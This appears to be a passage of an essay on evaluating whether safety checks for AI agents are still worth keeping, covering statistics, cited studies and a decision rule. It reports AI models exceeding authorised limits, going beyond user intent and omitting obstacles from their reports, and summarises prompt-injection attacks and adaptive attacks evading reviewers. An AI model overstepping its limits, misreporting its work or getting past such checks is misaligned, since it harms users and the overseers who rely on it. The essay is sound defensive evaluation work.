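| Log, if every refusal ended the run | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| Log, range of possible values | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Reruns from the point of refusal | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Someone who assumed that every refusal ends the run would have estimated that the looser interceptor prevented ten points of harm, but in the live test it prevented fewer than six. This mistake would have changed the decision, because Zhao and colleagues had set a limit of 25%, which the looser interceptor exceeded. The range for the stricter interceptor extends above 34.5% because a refusal could turn a harmless run into a harmful one.

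The reruns are a useful compromise. Zhao and colleagues saved the state of the sandbox before each high-scoring action, then restored it and ran only the steps after the refusal. Once they had the log, this took 15% of the agent calls required to test both interceptors live. The method requires an environment that a team can restore exactly, such as a simulated shop rather than a live one.

Logs also have to record when in a run harm happened. If an interceptor would have stopped a run at its third action, it could have prevented harm at the fourth but not at the second. In a test of interceptors that end the run, Zhao and colleagues could certify that harm stayed below 6.4% when the log recorded harm at each step. When the log recorded only whether harm occurred, the lowest upper bound they could certify was 15.9%.

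Logs from an old model are a poor basis for predicting a new model's behavior. When Zhao and colleagues replayed 99 logged runs, the original model reproduced all of them and a new model reproduced none. Earlier logs can also become unreliable when the instructions change. When the researchers told the agent about the interceptor, it gave up more often than expected from the earlier logs.

### Checking why the mitigation fired

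Someone has to check each firing of a mitigation to learn whether it caught a real defect. Elina first reported that Maat improved results in all six simulated business workflows. A later audit found that some of the scoring programs had given full marks to any run that Maat stopped early, whatever the reason. Elina then read all 94 stopped runs by hand. Maat had stopped a planted defect in 45 of them and a real defect that nobody had planted in 13. One was a proper referral to a person, and the other 35 were false alarms. When those 35 were counted as failures, four of the six workflows did worse with Maat than without it.

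Twenty-two of the false alarms occurred because Maat carried its state over from earlier trials, switched to its strictest checks, and then failed to recognise information that the agents had supplied. A team should therefore reset the mitigation as well as the agent between runs.

A validator that never fires also needs checking. It may be right every time, but Elina lists four other explanations: the tests may never have produced the defect, an earlier check may have stopped the run first, the agent may have corrected the planted error, or the rule may read the wrong field. Feeding the validator a few calls that it should reject is an easy way to detect this last problem.

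### When no failures appear

A model that commits no failures in a test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is *b*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *b*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *b* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation 3/*n* is known as the rule of three. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derived the exact version for small medical trials, where a doctor might see no side effects in a handful of patients and wrongly conclude that a drug is harmless.

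| Independent tasks, no failures | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Fifty clean runs are therefore compatible with one failure in every 17 or 18 tasks. How many runs a team needs depends on the decision. The shop's interceptor in the first example blocked more good actions than bad ones when the base rate was below about 2.2%, and 135 clean tasks would be enough to show that a model's rate is below that. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean tasks, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the same figure. If one task fails, the team needs 473 tasks, and if two fail, it needs 628.

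A reported rate of 0% means little without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a rate rounded to 0% may still include some failures.

### Intervals for small counts

The 95% confidence interval that most people learn first, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when failures are few. For 2 failures in 50 tasks, it runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, and for no failures it shrinks to a single point at zero, even though the model could still fail on other tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that this interval contained the true value too rarely, only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

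They recommend the Wilson interval, which for *k* failures in *n* tasks, with *q* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, is:

(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 2 failures in 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 13.5%. The top of that range is about twelve times the bottom, so a team with this result knows little more than that the model sometimes fails. The free Python library SciPy calculates the interval in one line of code. It also offers the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is wider than necessary on average and so a reasonable choice for a team that prefers to be cautious.

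### Why repeats are not independent

Suppose a model always fails one task out of 50 and never fails the others. Running each task ten times gives 10 failures in 500 runs. The failure rate is still 2%, but the evidence comes from only 50 tasks, so a confidence interval calculated as if there were 500 independent trials would be far too narrow.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, split the variation in an agent's results into a part between tasks and a part between repeats of the same task. With *n* tasks and *T* repeats of each, the variance of the estimated rate is:

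variance = (between-task variance)/*n* + (within-task variance)/(*n* × *T*)

Running each task more times reduces only the error from variation within tasks, while adding tasks also reduces the error from variation between tasks. If between-task variance is five times within-task variance and the budget is 400 runs, running 100 tasks 4 times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

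The intraclass correlation is the between-task share of the total variance. If it is *ρ*, then *n* × *T* runs are worth about this many independent ones:

*n* × *T* / (1 + (*T* − 1) × *ρ*)

Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 between repeated runs of the same task for two older OpenAI models on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. At those values, the 150 runs from 50 tasks run three times each give only as much information as 59 to 93 independent runs. The paper also gives a simpler standard error that divides by all *n* × *T* runs, which would understate the uncertainty here. Tasks written from one template have the same problem as repeats, since fifty rewordings of one cancellation request may all fail for the same reason.

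Repeated runs are still worthwhile when a team needs a verdict on each task. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority verdict of three runs matched it for 95%.

### Comparing paired runs

Running the same tasks with the mitigation off and on gives pairs of outcomes. Most pairs usually have matching outcomes, which give no evidence about which setup is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs that changed, meaning the recovered and disrupted runs. If the mitigation makes no difference overall, each changed pair is equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

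In one set of 100 factual questions, the critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested recovered 7 runs and disrupted 11. A fair coin tossed 18 times gives a split at least that uneven about 48% of the time, so this set alone is no evidence that the critic did harm. If the critic changes only five outcomes, even a 5–0 split gives a p-value of 0.06. A test therefore needs at least six changed outcomes to reach the usual 0.05 level, however many tasks it includes.

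Small benchmarks reach this limit quickly. *SudoBench* (2026) compares conditions on 45 paired scenarios. If the outcome changes in ten of them, at least nine must change in the same direction for the result to be significant, a net difference of about 18 percentage points. When few pairs change, *NeutronGym* (2026) recommends the exact coin-toss calculation over the common approximation. It also reports the counts along with the p-value, so readers can see how few runs a result depends on.

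A team can estimate in advance how many pairs it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain *g*, when a share *s* of pairs changes in either direction, the formula is roughly:

pairs needed = 7.85 × (*s* − *g*²) / *g*²

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number. This calculation is equivalent to the formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied to public leaderboards. In 40 comparisons of models, pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 compared with a standard formula for unpaired groups. Kotawala also warns against taking the group size from an ordinary sample-size calculator and multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two sets of results. In an example comparing success rates of 65% and 60%, this shortcut gives 515 pairs instead of the correct 1,028.

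### How much a small pilot can show

Vasudev and colleagues propose that the deploying team run a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the critic, to estimate the failure rate *p*, the recovery rate *r* and the disruption rate *d*. The team would then deploy the critic only if *p* exceeds the threshold *d* / (*r* + *d*) by a safety margin. Vasudev and colleagues don't say how large the margin should be.

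A pilot of 50 tasks is enough to rule out a mitigation that does serious damage. On factual questions, the critic disrupted 29.5% of all MiniMax-M2.1 runs and recovered 4%. At those rates, 50 tasks would produce about 15 disruptions and 2 recoveries, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.002).

A pilot of 50 tasks is too small for a model that seldom fails. At a base rate of 5%, it yields two or three failures on average, and about one such pilot in thirteen yields none, so recovery cannot be estimated. If the mitigation recovers one failure out of three, the Wilson interval for the recovery rate *r* runs from 6% to 79%. Collecting 30 failures would take about 600 tasks, and if the mitigation recovered half of those failures, the interval would still run from 33% to 67%.

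When a model usually fails, the disruption rate is hard to estimate because few runs succeed. The counts inferred earlier for the household-task pilot were 9 disruptions in 16 successful runs and 16 recoveries in 134 failed ones. These are consistent with a disruption rate from 33% to 77% and a recovery rate from 7% to 19%, so the threshold could be anywhere from about 64% to 91%, if we pair the extremes. The agent failed 89% of the time, which is within that range, so the pilot didn't clearly put it above the threshold. The uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest, because the 150 runs came from only 50 tasks.

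Such a pilot also could not confirm a small gain. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that, with three runs per task, their full tests could reliably detect only changes of about 5 points or more with 100 tasks and 4 points or more with 202. The largest gain they found in a full test was 2.8 points.

### A verdict that changed with more data

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, ran a much larger check on a simulated robot. A fixed control model moved the robot's arms. When it seemed to have stalled, a small neural network took over for 40 steps and then handed control back. They ran four tasks from the same starting scenes with and without this corrector, and judged it by whether:

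*ρ*/*β* > *b*/(1 − *b*)

Here *ρ* is the share of failed runs that the corrector rescues, *β* is the share of successful runs that it breaks, and *b* is the success rate without the corrector. This condition is the critic's threshold in other symbols. Replacing *ρ* with *r*, *β* with *d* and *b* with 1 − *p* gives *r*/*d* > (1 − *p*)/*p*, which rearranges to *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

| Task | Paired runs | *ρ*/*β* | *b*/(1 − *b*) | Verdict |
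|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a block with a hammer | 324 | 1.84 | 1.08 | Corrector helps |
| Rotating a QR code | 324 | 1.31 | 1.72 | Corrector doesn't help |
| Rotating a QR code | 972 | 1.61 | 1.55 | Too close to call |

After 324 pairs, the corrector was clearly below break-even on the QR-code task. After 972 pairs, including the original 324, it was just above. The estimated gain was 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from −2.9 to 4.2, so the larger sample doesn't show that the corrector helps, but it does show that the first conclusion was too strong. The first sample was at least three times the size of the pilot that Vasudev and colleagues propose, although its 324 pairs came from only 108 scenes with three repeats each. Because of those repeats, Sheng and colleagues put little weight on McNemar's test and calculated their intervals by resampling whole scenes, keeping the repeats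 together.

The experiment also included a placebo, a second run from the same scene with no corrector. On the hammer task, 63.5% of failed runs succeeded with the corrector, but 43.2% succeeded when the control model tried again without it. About two-thirds of the apparent rescues were therefore ordinary variation. The placebo doesn't change the estimated net gain, since a plain rerun also turns some successes into failures, but it keeps a team from crediting the corrector with rescues that a rerun would have produced anyway. The same applies to language-model agents, which also vary from run to run.

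Two other results also apply well to agents. The control model's success rate on the same 324 pairs varied by 14.5 points over eleven sessions with identical code, and Sheng and colleagues could not identify why. A team that measures the base rate one week and tests the mitigation the next could mistake this drift for a benefit, so it is safer to alternate runs with and without the mitigation in one session. On the hammer task, a simple script that moved the arm back to an earlier position did about as well as the neural network, which suggests testing a simple alternative alongside any complex mitigation.

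### Changing only the model

Elina tested Maat on a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and noticed that some planted defects never took effect because the model corrected them. This led to a proposal for a cross-model experiment, which Elina has not yet run. The workflow, random seeds, rules, planted defects and validator version would all stay the same. Only the model would change, to a stronger one and then to a cheaper one. For each model, Elina would measure four things:

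- how often a planted defect survives into the work that one agent passes to the next
- what share of those surviving defects the validator catches
- how many false alarms it raises
- what the whole run costs.

Elina predicts that the share of surviving defects will differ between models, but that the validator will treat the same defective work the same way whichever model produced it. The second half is true by construction for any fixed rule. *ChannelGuard* (2026) proves it formally for its own interceptor, and notes that the proof does not cover whether a given text will ever reach the check.

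The capture rate can still change with the model. For example, a validator that catches every wrong price but no wrong address will catch 80% of a model's failures if 80% are wrong prices and the rest are wrong addresses, but only 20% if those proportions are reversed. The experiment would be more useful if it counted captures separately for each type of defect. It would also need some runs without planted defects, to measure each model's base rate, and a record of how each task ended after the validator intervened.

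### Three models for the online shop

Suppose the shop is choosing between three models and wants to know whether each would need its cancellation interceptor. It draws 600 different requests from last month's traffic and runs each one with and without the interceptor. A run fails if the agent cancels an order it should have kept or keeps one it should have cancelled. The shop decides in advance to deploy the interceptor if the 95% interval for the change in success lies entirely above zero, leave it out if the interval lies entirely below zero, and collect more data otherwise. All the numbers are invented.

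| Over 600 tasks | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures without interceptor | 120 (20%) | 6 (1%) | 36 (6%) |
| 95% interval for failure rate | 17.0–23.4% | 0.5–2.2% | 4.4–8.2% |
| Recovered runs | 90 | 4 | 26 |
| Disrupted runs | 14 | 17 | 16 |
| Break-even failure rate | 3.7% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Change in success, in points | +12.7 | −2.2 | +1.7 |
| 95% interval for the change | 9.5 to 15.8 | −3.7 to −0.7 | −0.4 to 3.8 |
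| McNemar's p-value | below 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.16 |
| Decision | Deploy | Do not deploy | Collect more data |

For Model C, the calculation goes as follows. The recovery rate is 26/36, or 72%, and the disruption rate is 16/564, or 2.8%, so the break-even failure rate is 0.028 / (0.722 + 0.028), or about 3.8%. The change in success is (26 − 16)/600, or 1.7 points. With *s* = 42/600 as the share of pairs that changed and *g* as the gain, the approximate interval is:

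*g* ± 1.96 × √((*s* − *g*²)/600)

The decision is easy for Model A. Model B fails so rarely that the interceptor breaks about four good runs for every bad one it fixes. The interceptor therefore does more harm than good on Model B, unless a wrongful cancellation costs the shop more than about four times as much as a wrongful refusal.

Model C's failure rate of 6% is above its break-even rate of 3.8%, so a team that compared only these two figures would deploy the interceptor. But the interval shows that the interceptor might do slight harm. A 50-task pilot would have been even less informative, with about three failures, two recoveries and one disruption.

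How much more data the shop needs depends on the smallest gain that would matter to it. The formula for paired runs gives a total of about 1,370 pairs to detect a gain of two points, and about 5,490 to detect a gain of one point. The shop can reasonably add data in stages, which *CORE-RL* (2026) recommends for testing control systems because a large fixed sample wastes effort when the early results are clear. But if there is no real difference, a team that tests after every batch and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will report one more than 5% of the time. The shop can avoid this by planning from the start to test the data twice and requiring a p-value below 0.025 each time.

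The shop should also read the 16 disrupted runs. If one badly written rule caused half of the disruptions, correcting it might raise the gain from 1.7 points to 3. Because the shop would have chosen the correction to fit the old tasks, it would then have to test the corrected interceptor on new ones.

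## Whether to keep a mitigation the model rarely needs

If a wrongful refusal harms the shop as much as a wrongful cancellation, the shop should leave its interceptor off Model B, which fails on only 1% of requests. If a wrongful cancellation does much more harm, the interceptor may be worth keeping even though it rarely stops one, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

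### The case for removing it

A check that catches nothing still delays every call it examines, blocks some good actions, and needs maintenance whenever the tools, the policy or the data format change. Faulty rules in Elina's validator Maat stopped eight runs because an answer was legitimately empty, such as a patient's list of allergies, and four because they compared a correctly denied insurance claim with the payout for a valid one. In another run, Maat read transaction counts as tax rates.

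The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes a broader case for removal in a letter in The Batch's *Ling-1T Leads Non-Reasoning Performance, MCP Poses Security Risks, California Regulates AI*. Ng says that "ripping out scaffolding and letting the LLM do more" is common and often a good idea once a team has a smarter model. In one example, a model strips links and adverts from web pages before a second model uses them to write a report. A smarter second model can use the raw pages directly, and the clean-up step can introduce errors. Ng also sees many teams removing hard-coded constraints that once kept agents from going wrong. A workflow may have become too rigid if each step performs well but the whole does worse than a person would.

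This argument is strongest for steps like the clean-up, which act on every run. If such a step does more harm than good, a few hundred paired runs will probably show it. Paired runs reveal much less about a check against something that happens once in 100,000 runs, because a test of that size will probably contain no cases.

### What a measured zero leaves open

If a team sees no failures in 300 independent trials, the true rate could still be about 1%, or about 1,000 failures in 100,000 runs. The real number may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. Whether this uncertainty matters depends on how bad a failure would be.

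Suppose, with invented numbers, that the online shop's agent can cancel orders and delete old customer records. A wrongful cancellation costs €30 to fix. If the agent deletes records that the shop still needs and has no copy of, the loss is €200,000. The same interceptor guards both tools. It catches 90% of failures, wrongly blocks 2% of good actions at a cost of €2 each in staff time, and costs one cent per run.

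Write *L* for the cost of one failure, *k* for the cost of one false block and *h* for the running cost per run. With *b*, *c* and *f* as before, the interceptor is worth keeping if:

*b* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *b*) × *f* × *k* + *h*

The right-hand side comes to about €5,000 per 100,000 runs for either tool. The left-hand side depends on the true failure rate.

| True failure rate | Failures expected in 100,000 runs | Loss prevented, cancellations | Loss prevented, deletions |
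|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | €27,000 | €180 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | €2,700 | €18 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | €27 | €180,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | €2.70 | €18,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | €0.27 | €1,800 |

At a rate of 1 in 1,000 or below, 300 trials will most likely contain no failures, so they are too few to tell the last four rows apart. The break-even rate is about 1 in 540 for cancellations and 1 in 3.6 million for deletions. To show that the agent's rate is below break-even, the shop would need about 1,620 trials without a failure for cancellations and nearly 11 million for deletions. Ordinary testing could therefore justify removing the interceptor from cancellations but not from deletions.

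The formula also treats one loss of €200,000 as equal to 200 losses of €1,000. If the single loss would bankrupt a small shop, the shop has reason to keep the interceptor at even lower rates.

Imagining a large enough loss could seem to justify any check, and an agent with that many checks would be slow and often blocked. One safeguard is that *c* has to be the capture rate for the severe failure in particular. The shop can estimate this rate by planting bad deletions, and if the interceptor misses them all, the size of the loss is no reason to keep the interceptor. The shop may also have a cheaper way to reduce the loss. If a nightly backup cut the loss to €300, the break-even rate would rise to about 1 in 5,400.

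### When the model changes

The next version of a model may fail more often than the version on which a team measured the base rate. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the rates stayed low. Fine-tuning can also raise the failure rate, as it did for the clinical version of Llama 3.1 8B.

An upgrade can also lower one rate and raise another. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. A company that upgraded might therefore need its interceptor less but need a new mitigation for the omissions, which involve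 no tool call for an interceptor to stop.

A larger change appeared before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, when the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested early variants of the model, including one without the separate classifiers that screen biology requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one hazardous task on which earlier models had refused every request even without the classifiers. Anyone measuring base rates on those models would have concluded that the classifiers added no protection on this task. The first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests. In some of the other cases it replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one before helping, so not every answer was equally harmful.

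With the production safeguards on, the system refused every request throughout. OpenAI still supplied an updated variant that refused every request without the classifiers. SecureBio considers both the model's own refusals and the classifiers important, because an attacker might get past the classifiers and some trusted users may have them switched off.

OpenAI extended its monitoring to all external use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost", even though the model had shown lower base rates of misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised limits in 48% of cases when a task was difficult or impossible, and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI. Across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, however, GPT-6 Astra still drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.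 The decision shows that OpenAI thinks the extra monitoring is worth the compute, but it doesn't establish how much harm the monitoring prevents.

A team could instead remove the check and measure the base rate again at every upgrade. This is reasonable if the team controls when the version changes and can tolerate the failures a small test would miss.

### When someone is trying to cause the failure

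An attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail and then repeats them, so the base rate under attack can be far higher than in ordinary traffic. A test on last month's customer requests won't reveal the higher rate.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, accept that checking the database queries a model writes may add little if the model already refuses to write destructive ones. But they warn that refusal is not guaranteed, because it depends on the model, the provider, the context and the wording of the attack.

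They didn't test that check, but they measured how much refusal varies. They built a ticket-sales assistant and tried to make it open internal pages that outsiders can't reach. They ran four kinds of direct attack on each of seven models, ten times per kind.

| Model | Successful attacks, of 40 | Lowest and highest result for one kind, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 10 and 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 7 and 10 |
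| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 7 and 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 and 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 0 and 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

For both Gemini and GPT-oss, two kinds of attack failed every time and another kind succeeded every time. A team that tested only the attacks that failed would have measured a base rate of zero.

The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are also weaker evidence than they look. Forty independent failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 7%. These forty attempts were not independent, because each set of ten shared one conversation, and Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the attempts continued. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also chose not to refine their attacks against the models, which a determined attacker would do.

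Stricter instructions, including a list of permitted addresses, stopped all direct attacks on every model. With these instructions, successful indirect prompt injections fell from 5 in 10 to none for GPT-oss but rose from 6 to 10 for Llama. The rise could be chance, and the researchers had also changed the attack to get around the new instructions, as a real attacker could. They therefore recommend that the application's own code check the model's requests, which works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

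### Blocking or only logging

A team that doubts it needs a check could leave it in log-only mode. The check would no longer block good actions, and a rise in warnings would show that the base rate had changed, but the failures would still happen.

Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, compared two ways of handling safety warnings when agents are under attack. The agents drafted a plan, then used the same model to review it for unsafe steps. In one condition the program logged any warning and continued, and in the other it stopped the run.

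| Attack success, logging → blocking | 50 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% → 2.0% | 60.6% → 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.7% → 0.0% | 43.7% → 0.4% |
| Grok-4.3 | 41.4% → 0.0% | 62.2% → 31.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.7% → 0.0% | 48.1% → 0.1% |
| Grok-4 | 26.4% → 0.9% | 83.0% → 0.6% |

The capture rate is the share of attacks that the reviewer flags multiplied by the share of flags that stop the run. Under logging, no flags stop the run, so even a perfect reviewer would prevent no attacks. Every model resisted some attacks without being stopped, but Wang's formula leaves out the base rate and so wrongly predicts that almost every attack will succeed under logging.

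Without blocking, attacks succeeded least often against Grok-4 in the 50-task test and most often in the 200-task test. Someone who relied on the smaller test would have thought Grok-4 needed blocking least. A check that works in a small test can also fail in use. With blocking, no attacks succeeded against Grok-4.3 in the smaller test, but 31.7% did in the larger one because the program often couldn't parse the reviewer's verdict.

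Blocking stopped at most one of 50 harmless tasks for each model. One in 50 is compatible with a false-block rate of up to about 10%, so this test doesn't establish that blocking rarely stops harmless tasks.

The large reductions also depend on a powerful attacker. Wang mostly assumed that the attacker could change the agent's plan directly. When the attack came through tool results, it succeeded in about 2 of 110 runs with logging and 1 of 111 with blocking. A company whose attackers can reach only the tool results can expect a much smaller benefit, at least against attacks as simple as these.

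More persistent attackers can also lower a check's capture rate. With blocking on, the best of four defences Wang compared let through 1.1% of fixed attacks. When the attacker could try eight versions, 56% to 60% of attacks evaded it, depending on the kind of attack. A team that keeps a check to guard against attackers therefore has to keep testing it.

Logging is adequate when someone can read the warning and repair the damage in time. In one of Elina's simulated workflows, an agent repeatedly double-counted revenue, and Maat logged a warning without stopping the work. A person could still correct the total before anyone used it. Logging would not be adequate if an agent deleted records that had no backup, because no one could restore them after reading the warning.

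### What carries over to the next model

Elina's untested hypothesis is that a fixed rule treats the same faulty work alike whichever model produced it. This helps explain why such a rule can be worth keeping as a safeguard. If the hypothesis is right, a rule that catches an inflated insurance payout from the current model will catch the same payout from a later one, and upgrading the model changes only how often inflated payouts occur. The team can plant a few bad payouts to confirm that the rule works, even if the current model never produces one.

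Having a model review its own plans gives less assurance, because replacing the model also replaces the reviewer. Wang tested ten open-weight models as reviewers and scored how much harm they let through when the attacker's goal was hidden. The scores ranged from 0.16 for a 12-billion-parameter model to 0.99 for a 70-billion-parameter one, so a larger model is not necessarily a better reviewer.

The hypothesis applies only when the work is the same, and a new model may do the same job differently. Some of Maat's false alarms occurred because it checked only one place for a source, while the agents had given a source for each item. A new model that formats its answers differently could trigger this kind of fault on every run. The team should therefore measure false blocks again after an upgrade, even with a fixed rule.

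### A rule for deciding

The team should first ask whether anyone could undo the worst failure that the mitigation can stop. If a severe failure is easy to reverse, the team can treat it as a minor one.

| Worst failure the check can stop | False blocks are cheap | False blocks are costly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and irreversible | Keep blocking, even after a clean test | Keep blocking, but only on the actions that can cause the harm |
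| Minor or reversible, with exposure to attack | Keep blocking | Log only, and block if attack tests or logs show a rate above break-even |
| Minor or reversible, without exposure to attack | Log only, and remove once tests put the rate below break-even | Remove, and test again at each upgrade |

The team should compare the break-even rate with the top of the base rate's confidence interval, rather than with the measured rate. If outsiders can influence what the agent reads, the interval should come from tests that include attacks. The rule for severe failures applies only to checks that catch such failures when the team plants them in tests. Elina describes Maat as a weaker fit where errors are harmless or easy to reverse.

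With Model B, the shop would keep blocking forbidden cancellations. A failure rate of 1% is well above the break-even rate of about 1 in 540, because a wrongful cancellation costs €30 and a false block only €2. The interceptor is worth its cost even though it breaks good runs more often than it fixes bad ones. Customers may also try to talk the agent into a forbidden cancellation, which could push the failure rate higher. The shop would block deletions too, because a false block only leaves an old record in the database until someone approves its removal.
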